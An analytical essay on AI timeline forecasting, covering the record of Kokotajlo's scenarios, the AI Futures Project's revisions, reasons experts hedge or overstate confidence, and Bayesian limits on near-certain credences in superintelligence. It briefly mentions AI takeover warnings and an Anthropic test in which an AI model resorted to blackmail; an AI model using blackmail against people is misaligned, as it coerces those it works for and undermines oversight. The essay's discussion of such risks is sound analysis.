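Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has the best-known record among the bold forecasters. In August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT, he wrote "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of how AI might develop. He expected developers to shift their focus from making models bigger to having them write "notes to self" before answering, much as reasoning models now do. He also expected developers to organise models into "bureaucracies", which resemble today's teams of agents, and the age of the AI assistant to arrive in 2026.

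A LessWrong user graded the story's claims about 2022 to 2024 in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025). Of 35 claims, 19 were totally correct, 9 were ambiguous or partly correct and 7 were wrong. (The last two figures are sums of the yearly counts, because the published totals are each one too low.) Seven of the nine claims about 2022 were totally correct, compared with seven of the sixteen about 2024. The technical claims did better than those about society, and if anything Kokotajlo underestimated AI. The grader spent about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after consulting Eli Lifland, who works with Kokotajlo. The exact numbers don't mean much, but the story was clearly far more accurate than most of what people wrote about AI in 2021.

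Kokotajlo discussed his wrong predictions with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had expected far more AI propaganda than there has been, and thought it would split the internet into separate political worlds. He had also expected companies to train agents on video games, and new factories to end the chip shortage by 2024. He underestimated how many people would use chatbots, but correctly predicted that AI would not yet raise GDP growth.

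One accurate scenario could be luck. If fifty people wrote detailed scenarios and each had a 5% chance of doing this well by accident, there would be a 92% chance that at least one succeeded, and that is the one people would now be reading. A second forecast by the same person is a better test, because readers can single out that person before the results come in.

### Grading "AI 2027"

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) published that second forecast in April 2025. In its scenario, AI takes over all coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Many readers took this to mean that the authors thought AGI more likely than not by 2027. In November 2025, the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year, the single most likely one, and that their median years were somewhat later. For example, someone might give AGI a 20%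 chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spread the remaining 55% thinly over later years. The modal year would be 2027, but the median would fall after 2029.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with what happened in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. In February they estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, and in July, with more data, they raised this to about 75%. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule. At 65% of the predicted pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would have run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

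Results varied widely around the average. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the scenario had AI rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, a gain less than a fifth as large as predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of their published curve, which contained an error. The overall figure also depends on the method, since averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%, and the median prediction gives 84%.

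The authors graded their own work and may have been lenient, but they published their figures and chose the less flattering average. By August, they thought events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. That is a good result for such an aggressive forecast, though it covers only the least controversial part of the scenario. The boldest claims, about AI automating research and becoming superintelligent, concern 2027.

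### From 2027 to 2032 and back

The AI Futures Project forecasts several milestones separately, and readers often mix them up. An Automated Coder is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at AI research as a whole that a company would prefer it to a team of the best human researchers working without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project defines superintelligence, a further step, as an AI whose lead over the best humans is twice as large as the best humans' lead over the median professional.

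When *AI 2027* came out, the project's model gave medians of 2027 to 2028 for a superhuman coder, a milestone close to the Automated Coder. Lifland already distrusted the model and put his own median at 2030. In December 2025, a rebuilt model gave 2032. The AI Futures Project attributed this shift mostly to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and less to events in the world. Kokotajlo still felt that the Automated Coder was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. The table shows how the two men's personal medians moved after that.

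| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early to mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | Later than Kokotajlo |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

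In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to new evidence. AI's performance on long coding tasks had improved faster than they expected, and Claude Opus 4.6 impressed Kokotajlo enough that he lowered the standard he thought an Automated Coder had to meet.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two more ways of estimating the date, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. All the methods gave similar dates, which made the three forecasters somewhat more confident. They still disagreed greatly about how late the Automated Coder might come. Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

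METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November. Lifland and colleagues had given the acceleration it implied less than a 4% chance, even on their most optimistic forecaster's settings. Five days later, all of them expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simplest extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. They also gave a Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, depending on the forecaster. These are not forecasts of superintelligence in 2027, because even a Top-Expert-Dominating AI wouldn't have to greatly exceed the best humans.

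### Reactions in November 2026

Others changed their minds that month too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had earlier argued for a slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Christiano wants developers to pause because he thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, though he is warning of a possibility, not giving a median forecast. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Christiano, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

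Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of these changes but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, though he would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. He thinks many people were only correcting an earlier failure to take the companies' own accounts seriously, and should have changed their views months earlier.

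Williams, a sceptic, concedes that believers seem to have forecast AI capabilities better than many of their critics. He remains doubtful partly because extraordinary events are rare and require extraordinary evidence. In the interview with Collier, Kokotajlo had already objected that the same rule would have led people two hundred years ago to reject the Industrial Revolution. Collier replied that at almost any moment in history, it would have been correct to predict that you wouldn't live through such a revolution. Both are right, so the rule is useful only until there is good evidence about the particular case.

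### Responsiveness or weak grounds?

Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes, so revisions alone are no reason for distrust. Believers also sometimes move their dates later. In August 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the very fast progress he had thought plausible for that year had not happened. He had thought AI might by then succeed half the time on software tasks of eight hours. Instead, progress was perhaps 50% faster than its historical rate.

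Probability theory limits how much a rational person should expect to change their mind. If someone's credence in a yes-or-no claim starts at *p*, the squared changes should add up, on average, to *p*(1 − *p*) by the time the question is settled. Starting from 50%, the expected total is 0.25. A person who drops from 50% to 20% and then rises to 60% has already reached that total (0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25), with the question still open. Unusual news can push one person above the average, but forecasters who regularly exceed it are reacting to noise or correcting their own mistakes.

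The AI Futures Project's April 2026 change followed new measurements and looks like ordinary learning. The move to 2032 came from fixing a model, so the earlier dates had rested partly on a mistake. The November change was a response to important evidence, but the forecasters admitted that they couldn't yet explain why the evidence differed so much from their model's predictions, and METR's estimate of AI's contribution was itself a guess. Their willingness to publish all this makes them more trustworthy as people, but nobody should hold their dates with near-certainty, since a single report moved them by a year or more. The revisions are much weaker evidence about whether superintelligence will ever come, because none of them concerned that question.

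### From capabilities to superintelligence

Believers can fairly claim that people who expected a lot from AI have made better forecasts than people who didn't. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews admits that he thought acquaintances who devoted their careers to AI in the 2010s were making a bad bet, and that their choice worked out better than he could have imagined. But he distinguishes this mistake from his failure to adopt their exact assessment of AI's dangers. Similarly, someone could have been right that AI would become hugely important but be wrong that it will become superintelligent.

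Kokotajlo makes a similar point about his own record. Asked how much his success with the 2021 story should increase trust in *AI 2027*, he told Collier "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". The later scenario covers fewer years but more technological change, including new kinds of AI system and an intelligence explosion, and each added step is another chance for the forecast to be wrong.

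The results so far also fit more than one future. Suppose that in 2022 someone gave a 50% chance to AI stalling early, 25% to it advancing quickly but levelling off short of superintelligence, and 25% to it advancing quickly all the way to superintelligence. Suppose also that the results since then had a 10% chance of occurring if AI was going to stall early and an 80% chance in either other case. By Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility by how likely it made the evidence, the chance of an early stall falls to 11% and each of the others rises to 44%. That person should now consider superintelligence much more likely than before, but still no more likely than AI levelling off short of it.

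Forecasts about the automation of research are a better test, because a lasting speed-up in research would distinguish those two futures. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will prove right or wrong within thirteen months. The forecast assumes that companies and governments don't deliberately slow development, so it couldn't be scored if they did.

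## Why do people who expect superintelligence hedge, and what pushes them the other way?

Forecasters have good reason to qualify what they say about superintelligence, because they have gotten dates wrong often enough. People also hedge because of who is listening. A researcher who tells colleagues that superintelligence is likely within ten years may tell a senator only that AI could bring risks. Money, loyalty and the wish for attention can instead make people sound more certain than they are.

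### Telling doubt from tact

People who hedge to suit their audience should hedge less among friends or when they answer anonymously. Doubt should lead to much the same hedging whoever is listening, because the evidence doesn't change with the audience.

A single public hedge is therefore poor evidence of doubt. Suppose that when talking to an official, 90% of people with real doubts hedge, and so do 70% of people who are confident but fear ridicule. A hedge then favours real doubt by only 9 to 7. If 80% of the doubters also hedge among friends, but only 10% of the confident people do, hearing the same person hedge there too would favour doubt by a further 8 to 1. But a gap between someone's public and private statements doesn't show which was sincere, because people may exaggerate to friends who admire bold forecasts.

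Bets are another test, since people who exaggerate often back down when they have to risk money, but bets work badly for superintelligence. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten tried to turn into a bet a forecast that gave a 25% chance of AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027. They disagreed about what the forecast implied for employment, what "knowledge work" meant and whether to count new jobs, and one remarked that $1,000 might be worth almost nothing by then. Even someone certain of superintelligence could reasonably refuse such a bet, so a refusal is weak evidence of doubt.

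Some people hedge even though they have no wish to soften their message. MIRI warns that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, yet in *The Problem* it says only that it would be "moderately surprised" if superintelligence took two more decades to arrive. An organisation willing to give that warning has little reason to be timid about the date, so its doubt is probably real.

### Numbers instead of verdicts

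Many hedges in the rationalist community follow from its rules for good thinking. Members try to give probabilities instead of verdicts and to score their forecasts afterwards, as Kokotajlo and Lifland did with *AI 2027*. They also distrust certainty, partly because new evidence can never change a probability of exactly 0 or 1. In his Astral Codex Ten review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander describes most people in AI safety, including himself, as "uncertain and confused".

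Members apply the same rules to sceptics. *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, much more tentatively than before. They named putting away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any, and scoring 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50% and 60%, and within months a new method reached about 70%.

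Yudkowsky concluded that the panelists had acted confident for an audience that disliked hype. He was guessing at their motives, but his question was good because it turned their verdict into forecasts that could be proved wrong within two years.

Disagreement over numbers can also obscure what people agree on. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* and the discussion below it, Nate Soares (2025) argues that this happens when people in AI safety talk to officials. Some of them put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 25%, and others put it above 90%. Soares thinks that when an official asks how bad things look, they answer with that dispute in mind and forget to mention that both sides consider the race to superintelligence reckless, so the official hears only uncertainty.

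Commenters offered other explanations for the same behaviour. One guessed that people broadcast uncertainty mainly because they fear their position is unpalatable. Another hedged because they were unsure what to do. For someone at 25%, they argued, a movement to stop AI makes things worse in many possible futures. The commenter compared this with the Iranian leftists who argued for ending the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Nobody in the discussion had data on which explanation was most common.

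### The fear of seeming strange

Peter Hurford (2014), in *You have a set amount of “weirdness points”. Spend them wisely*, gave a popular name to another reason for hedging. Hurford was writing for effective altruists, who look for the most effective ways to do good. People take strange opinions less seriously, he argued, and one strange opinion makes a person's others seem stranger. So someone who asks friends to become vegan, arrange to have their bodies frozen and give half their income to MIRI will meet a lot of resistance, but might succeed with just one of these requests. Gwern describes a similar "idiosyncrasy budget" and credits the economist Robin Hanson with the advice to conform in most things and pick one's battles.

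Hurford suggested that effective altruists might save points on AI, among other subjects, by leaving its risks to MIRI and not discussing them much on 80,000 Hours, a careers advice site. Someone who followed this advice to get a hearing on malaria could be 90% sure of superintelligence and still say little about it, so readers couldn't infer their credence from their silence.

Hurford was sceptical of his own evidence, and readers raised further objections. Some argued that the supply of points isn't fixed, because an unorthodox idea can attract influential people who enjoy such ideas. Others worried that people who keep making their beliefs palatable lose track of what is true. One reader wrote that the idea had mostly made them afraid to do anything. In 2022, Hurford wrote that people had taken the post more seriously than he wanted, that the movement could now risk being weird, and that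 he was unsure whether the post had done more good than harm. The post and its replies show that some people thought about rationing their strange opinions, but they aren't evidence that rationing persuades anyone.

### Waiting for permission to worry

Yudkowsky has a different explanation, based on a social psychology experiment. In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of the students who were alone, 75% responded to the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors pretending not to care. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody responded, even when the smoke made them cough. If each student had acted independently, with a 75% chance of responding, at least one would have responded in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³).

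Yudkowsky thinks each student tried to look calm while checking the others, who were doing the same. A fire alarm ends this deadlock because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. People readily leave when an alarm rings, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, so he infers that doubt about the fire wasn't what held the students back. He thinks people who feel unsure about AGI may likewise be mistaking a fear of looking foolish for doubt. He predicts that no event will act as an alarm for AGI, because people will always be able to argue about what each new sign means.

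The experiment is good evidence that the presence of others can keep people quiet, but weaker evidence about why, because two calm companions are also a reason to think the smoke is harmless. The analogy also can't show that superintelligence is coming. The experimenters had made the smoke, so any student who inferred a fire was wrong. The same deadlock could silence doubters in a company or on a forum where everyone else seems to expect superintelligence.

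### Officials, employers and missed dates

People who want to influence governments often worry about their credibility. Soares describes a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, where he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds. Their boldest statement was that future AIs might help Iranians work out how to build nuclear material. The official replied with much bigger worries, including that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, in a process that could start in as little as three years. The guests later told Soares they were surprised.

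If the story is accurate, the guests hedged for their audience and misjudged it. They hedged by changing the subject, not by stating a lower probability, so listeners would have had no hint of what they expected. But this is a single anecdote from someone whose advice it supports, and some people in Washington may talk about biological weapons or nuclear material because those dangers worry them most.

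People who know that their employer will read a draft may choose milder words from the start, even if the employer forbids nothing. When Joe Carlsmith left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, he wrote a post about his reasons and showed it to the communications staff of both organisations before publishing it. He added that he spoke only for himself, and nothing suggests that anyone asked him to change anything.

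OpenAI once applied much stronger pressure. On the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander recalls that when Kokotajlo left, OpenAI told him to sign a non-disparagement agreement or lose his stock options. Kokotajlo refused, and after the story became national news, OpenAI agreed to stop imposing the condition on employees. Although the agreement wasn't about forecasts, an employee who thinks OpenAI is close to building something dangerous can hardly say so without criticising the company.

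Forecasters may also stay vague because they fear ridicule if a date passes. In late November 2026, Dean Valentine wrote in *Cold Takes* that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, a step short of superintelligence, had about a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He also rejected the suggestion that, if it didn't arrive by then, this would "discredit" the people who expect it soon.

The arithmetic supports Valentine, because an event with a 20% chance should fail to happen four times in five. If a rival had given it 2%, its failure to happen would favour the rival by only 98 to 80, or about 1.2 to 1, while its happening would favour Valentine by 10 to 1. But readers may remember the date and forget the probability, as happened with *AI 2027*. A forecaster who leaves out the date avoids this, but can't get credit for getting the timing right.

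### The argument for plain speaking

Soares thinks such caution usually backfires. He argues that listeners notice when speakers seem ashamed of a belief, and that a mild proposal looks suspicious coming from someone who expects a catastrophe. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that by his account more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, a friend of Soares who had helped write the bill concluded it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares thought it had been too timid. Politicians such as J.D. Vance and Ted Cruz were talking about AI regulation as a burden on an ordinary industry, which suggested to him that nobody had made the real fear clear. He admits that he and his friend both read the evidence as support for what they already believed, so it couldn't settle the argument.

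Soares's newer evidence came from the reception of the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They approached about seven national security professionals for endorsements, and five praised it strongly. But most elected officials declined to comment, as did most people who work in AI. The endorsements show that a blunt message can win support, but not that it wins more than a cautious one, because nobody tried a gentler book on the same readers. A critic in the comments thought officials had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had improved. Soares replied that he had already found political staff receptive in the summer of 2023.

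Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, agreed that people shouldn't seem ashamed of what they believe, but objected to presenting contested claims as obvious. Listeners may wonder whether the speaker thinks they're idiots, and then keep their objections to themselves. He tries to signal that "AI is a huge deal" is easier to accept than the claim that AI might want to take our stuff. Soares answered that he wasn't asking anyone to pretend to be certain. Their positions are largely compatible, since someone who gives superintelligence a 40% chance this decade can say so firmly, without apologising for the number or treating it as common sense.

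Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, was harsher in 2026. He accused Anthropic, and some people in and around Open Philanthropy, of a cagey style that makes AI sound reassuringly mundane. He thought Anthropic should be judged by its average statement, weighted by how prominently the company displayed it, rather than by its most alarming quotations, and that it was failing by that standard. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but only when an interviewer asked for a number. Amodei had also described long-term risks as abstract and distant when speaking to lawmakers, though he expected very powerful AI soon.

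In a reply that Bensinger quotes, Alexander wrote that Anthropic's leaders hadn't called the situation hopeless because "they genuinely believe something different from you". Bensinger answered that he had never asked them to call it hopeless. A company can think it has a chance of making superintelligence safe and still warn the public plainly. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy made a more general case for quiet work. He credited progress mostly to people who had worked behind the scenes for years, and considered public argument perhaps necessary but far from sufficient.

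Bensinger's best evidence is the contrast between what Amodei told lawmakers and what he expects himself, because it compares what one person says in different settings. Bensinger was less reliable when he inferred beliefs from tone. He took a short book review by the philosopher Will MacAskill as a sign that MacAskill wasn't too worried about AI. Shlegeris pointed out that MacAskill had called the risk of an AI takeover "enormously important", and thought MacAskill put it at perhaps 5%. If so, MacAskill sounded milder than MIRI because his estimate was lower, not because he was hiding a higher one.

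### What 1,171 employees signed

In July 2026, Amodei signed a much more public warning, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). He was one of 1,171 employees of AI companies who signed it, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement is only a few sentences long, and it qualifies some claims heavily and others not at all.

| Subject | What the signatories assert | How they qualify it |
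|---|---|---|
| Benefits | AI could create a dramatically better future | This is "not guaranteed" |
| Automated AI research | The leading companies believe that they could be close to it | They report the companies' belief, not their own, and add "could" |
| Faster progress | Automation will accelerate AI progress | It is hard to predict exactly how much |
| Loss of control | There is a "real risk" that AI advances beyond our ability to understand or control it | They give no probability or date |
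| Buying time | Society may need the option to do so | "May", and only the option |
| Competition | Companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone | None |
| Missing tools | The world can't yet deliberately pace progress at the frontier | None |

The signatories hedge nearly every claim about the future, and their unqualified claims are about the present. They do assume that automated research will speed up progress, and express doubt only about how much. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a slowdown would need, but they don't ask anyone to slow down, and they never mention superintelligence. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of superintelligence within ten years at 10% or 95%.

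The comments beneath the statement show how wide that range may be. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that the leading companies had nearly reached AI that surpasses "even the best people" by most measures of intelligence. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Laura Weidinger of Google was far more guarded, and began with "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". Only 76 signatories, or about 6%, left comments, and those with strong opinions were probably the most likely to do so.

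Zhao and Gao hedged much less when they wrote alone, so the statement's cautious wording isn't evidence that they have doubts. A text meant for more than a thousand signatures can include only claims that its most cautious signatory will accept. The hedges may therefore come from the need to agree on the words rather than from doubt or fear. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed partly because the statement helps to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm would create common knowledge, and that nothing in AI ever could. The signatures were at least a partial alarm, though about the need to prepare rather than the arrival of superintelligence.

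### Agreement that nobody posts

While a joint statement hides disagreement, online forums may exaggerate it. Valentine argues that people participate in LessWrong mainly by offering their own perspectives. Those who agree with what prominent members have written stay quiet, while someone eventually posts every plausibly defensible view. On this account, the posts show a far wider range of opinion than the smartest members take seriously, which makes it harder for those members to act together on what they do believe.

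The effect could be large. Suppose 80 of a forum's 100 members think superintelligence is likely within ten years. If 5% of them post about it once and 60% of the other 20 do, readers will see 4 posts from believers and 12 from doubters. Three-quarters of the posts would then express a view that only a fifth of the members hold.

Valentine gives no such figures. His evidence is his own experience of the site, including his habit of not bothering to state what he agrees with. He wrote *Cold Takes* to correct this by listing opinions he expected almost everyone there to share, such as that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will probably arrive within three years. But he could only guess that others agreed, since by his own account they wouldn't say so. Some people might also stay silent because they doubt the majority view and don't want an argument. Comparing an anonymous poll of readers with a count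 of recent posts would test the claim with fairly little effort.

### Money and marketing

Companies that sell AI gain when people believe it will soon be extraordinarily powerful. On *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Alexander mentions the common complaint that nobody in AI can be trusted because they all have so much money invested in the hype. Kokotajlo doesn't fit this complaint well, since he was willing to lose his stock options and still predicts superintelligence within a few years.

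The commercial motive also encourages only some kinds of confidence. A company wants customers to think that its product will be powerful, but not that it will be catastrophic. Bensinger accuses Anthropic of putting far more effort into conveying how powerful and exciting the technology is than into conveying its hazards. Listeners therefore have more reason to be suspicious when a company says that superintelligence is near, or that everything is under control, than when it warns of danger. But warnings may also serve a company's interests. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who suspects some chief executives of wanting regulations that would protect them from new competitors. Andreessen invests in AI himself and has his own reasons to oppose regulation.

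The need for money can also push people towards certainty. When Alexander was choosing AI projects to fund, he asked MIRI why he should support it instead of newer groups with more staff or more famous spokespeople. According to Astral Codex Ten, MIRI's answer was "moral clarity". An organisation that stands out for its certainty would lose some of its appeal if it began to doubt. In his post in favour of courage, Soares also asks readers to preorder his book. Neither case suggests dishonesty, and Yudkowsky was predicting the singularity long before there was much money in it. But donors and readers reward a clear message, so the people they hear from most are probably more certain than the average person in the field.

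Researchers who want attention from governments have a reason to be vivid. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team on the company's "blackmail exercise", a test in which an AI model resorted to blackmail. The researcher said its purpose was to have results "visceral enough to land with people" when described to policymakers. By contrast, the guests at Soares's dinner had toned down their message for the same sort of audience. Officials who hear only the most memorable results may misjudge how typical they are, even if none are exaggerated.

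### From "if" to "when"

Belief in superintelligence can also become part of belonging to a group. People who expect it are more likely to answer surveys about it. They are also more likely to work in AI safety and join forums on the subject, so they spend much of their time with others who expect it too. Yudkowsky himself describes how this can distort belief, using the example of fans who shout that their team will win and may confuse the thrill of shouting with a real expectation of victory.

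In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport accuses the rationalists of something similar. He argues that they spent years working out what would happen *if* a dangerous AI existed, and that after ChatGPT appeared and progress suddenly seemed fast, many of them slid into asking what would happen *when* it did. In his view, they had thought about the question for so long that they couldn't resist feeling vindicated, or seeing themselves as humanity's potential saviours. Newport was reacting to an interview in which, by his account, Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would be disastrous but not how anyone would build it. He compares this to a lecture on fences for cloned tyrannosaurs by someone who hasn't shown that cloning one is possible.

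Newport offers this history only "as best I can tell", and it fits earlier writing poorly. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if the Singularity could happen, it would, and Yudkowsky was forecasting its date in 2001. Some rationalists may well have changed their wording after ChatGPT, and counting "if" and "when" in posts from before and after its release could show how many. But even a clear shift wouldn't show that group feeling caused it, because ChatGPT was also evidence about how fast AI could improve. People defending an identity would tend to welcome evidence for their side and ignore evidence against it. At least one prominent member of the AI safety community, Greenblatt, instead responded to disappointing progress in 2025 by moving his forecast to later dates.

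A commenter called Steven, who works on making superintelligence safe but doubts that language models will lead to it, answered Newport's analogy. He said that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions of dollars on cloning a tyrannosaur, and some founders of the field warned that it could end in human extinction, it would be sensible to talk about fences. He also argued that sceptics who are at least 95% sure that superintelligence is more than twenty years away are far too confident, though reasonable people might hold any probability between 20% and 80%. Newport had written that the best coding models struggled to produce much beyond basic demonstrations. That was soon out of date, and by October 2026 AI was writing most of Google DeepMind's production code.

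### An older belief inside the surveys

Fisher and Severini trace this confidence much further back. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams took the growth of coal production as a sign that all technological progress was accelerating. He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Vinge and Kurzweil drew similar conclusions from computer chips, and Kurzweil went on to call the Singularity humanity's "destiny".

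Bostrom rejected Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments in *Superintelligence* and relied on surveys of experts instead. But Fisher and Severini think the experts had probably absorbed the same beliefs about the Singularity, especially since many came from AGI conferences. If so, the surveys made an old belief look like a scientific finding, and people who call superintelligence merely probable are still relying on the views of people who called it inevitable.

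This is an inference, since nobody asked the respondents where their opinions came from. Fisher and Severini also quote some evidence against it. In 2007, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel observed that the "vast majority" of AI researchers were deeply sceptical of Kurzweil's outlook, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such thinking was pervasive among them a few years later. Bostrom and Müller's survey suggests that the influence was real but limited. The most-cited researchers, who were probably less exposed to ideas about the Singularity, were much less confident than people at the AGI conferences, but they still thought it as likely as not that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within thirty years.

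Fisher and Severini also argue that believing AGI is inevitable makes it more likely, because companies and governments that believe this will race to be first. If AGI ever does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. A chief executive who calls superintelligence inevitable is therefore also encouraging rivals to build it, perhaps unintentionally. Alarming forecasts could have the opposite effect if they persuaded governments to stop the race.

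### Motives and truth

Few of these explanations rest on measurements. OpenAI's agreement, Carlsmith's consultation with two employers and the wording of the employees' statement are documented, and the smoke experiment measured a real effect, though not in people thinking about AI. Soares and Bensinger rely on anecdotes and selected quotations. The most sweeping claims, from Yudkowsky, Valentine, Newport, and Fisher and Severini, are conjectures about what large numbers of people secretly believe or why they believe it.

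Even a proven motive wouldn't show that a belief was false. Suppose an AI company that wanted to attract investors had a 90% chance of announcing that superintelligence was near if that was true, and a 60% chance if it was false. The announcement would still be evidence for the claim, because it would be 1.5 times as likely if the claim was true. If the company was equally likely to make the announcement either way, listeners should ignore it. The announcement would count against the claim only if the company was more likely to make it when the claim was false, for instance because its research had stalled and it badly needed money.

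Motives matter less when a speaker gives an argument that others can check. For example, whether *r* is above 1 doesn't depend on whether the speaker owns shares in Anthropic. The claim that someone is hiding their confidence also needs evidence. A researcher at an AI company may have several reasons to conceal a 95% credence in superintelligence, but a colleague with a 30% credence may use the same cautious words.

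## What would justify a credence of 95 or 99 per cent?

Someone who is privately 95% sure of superintelligence may be well calibrated or badly overconfident. Probability theory alone can't determine the right number, because they must first judge how likely superintelligence was before considering the evidence, and how strong that evidence is. Together, those judgements determine how confident they should be. Near-certainty is much easier to justify for some claims about superintelligence than for others.

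### Cromwell's rule

The statistician Dennis Lindley advised people never to use a probability of exactly 0 or 1, except for statements that logic settles, such as 2 + 2 = 4. He named this Cromwell's rule after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland's general assembly to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". In Lindley's example, people should leave a small chance, perhaps one in a million, that the moon is made of green cheese. If they give it zero, even astronauts returning with samples of the cheese can't change their minds.

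*0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* (Yudkowsky, 2008) explains the rule with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 50% credence is odds of 1 to 1, 90% is 9 to 1, and 99% is 99 to 1. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A credence of 100% would mean infinite odds, and no finite amount of evidence can raise finite odds to infinity. Yudkowsky isn't even certain that a die will show a number from 1 to 6, since it might land on its edge.

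The rule barely constrains people who are confident about superintelligence, because a credence of 99.9999% satisfies it. "Nothing is certain" is a good reason not to say 100%, but it doesn't justify saying 70% instead of 99%. The rule applies equally to sceptics, because someone who gives superintelligence a probability of zero could not consistently raise it on any evidence, even the arrival of superintelligence itself.

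### How much evidence 99% takes

To move from 50% to 99%, someone needs evidence that is 99 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. If they start at 10%, their odds must rise from 1:9 to 99:1, so the evidence must be 99 × 9 = 891 times as likely if the claim is true.

| Starting credence | Likelihood ratio needed for 95% | Likelihood ratio needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,881 | 9,801 |
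| 10% | 171 | 891 |
| 50% | 19 | 99 |
| 80% | about 5 | about 25 |

High credences are further apart than they look as percentages. Going from 95% to 99% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5, meaning the evidence is about five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The same evidence would move someone from 50% to 84%. Going from 99.99% to 99.999% takes a ratio of 10.

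The evidence can accumulate gradually. Five independent findings, each 2.5 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, have a combined ratio of about 98 (2.5⁵), which is almost enough to go from 50% to 99%. But much of the evidence about AI isn't independent, as with the results of the 2022 tournament. Someone who counts a record benchmark score, a rise in AI companies' revenue and a proof of a famous conjecture as three separate findings, each with a ratio of 2.5, will multiply their odds by almost 16. If all three follow from the same improvement in language models, the correct multiplier might be closer to 3.

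### Where to start

All these calculations need a prior, the credence someone holds before considering the evidence. For a coin or an insurance claim, people can take the prior from past frequencies. The arrival of superintelligence would be a one-time event, and some people deny that such events have probabilities. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* defends giving them probabilities, with examples such as whether people will land on Mars before 2050. If Alexander is right, a credence in superintelligence is legitimate, but its prior needs a source other than past frequencies.

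Williams calls his demand for extraordinary evidence "default scepticism", and applies it to the prediction that AI will cause the largest and fastest transformation in human history within a few years. Suppose someone gives that prediction a prior probability of 1%. Very strong evidence, 100 times more likely to appear if the prediction is true than if it is false, would raise their credence only to about 50%.

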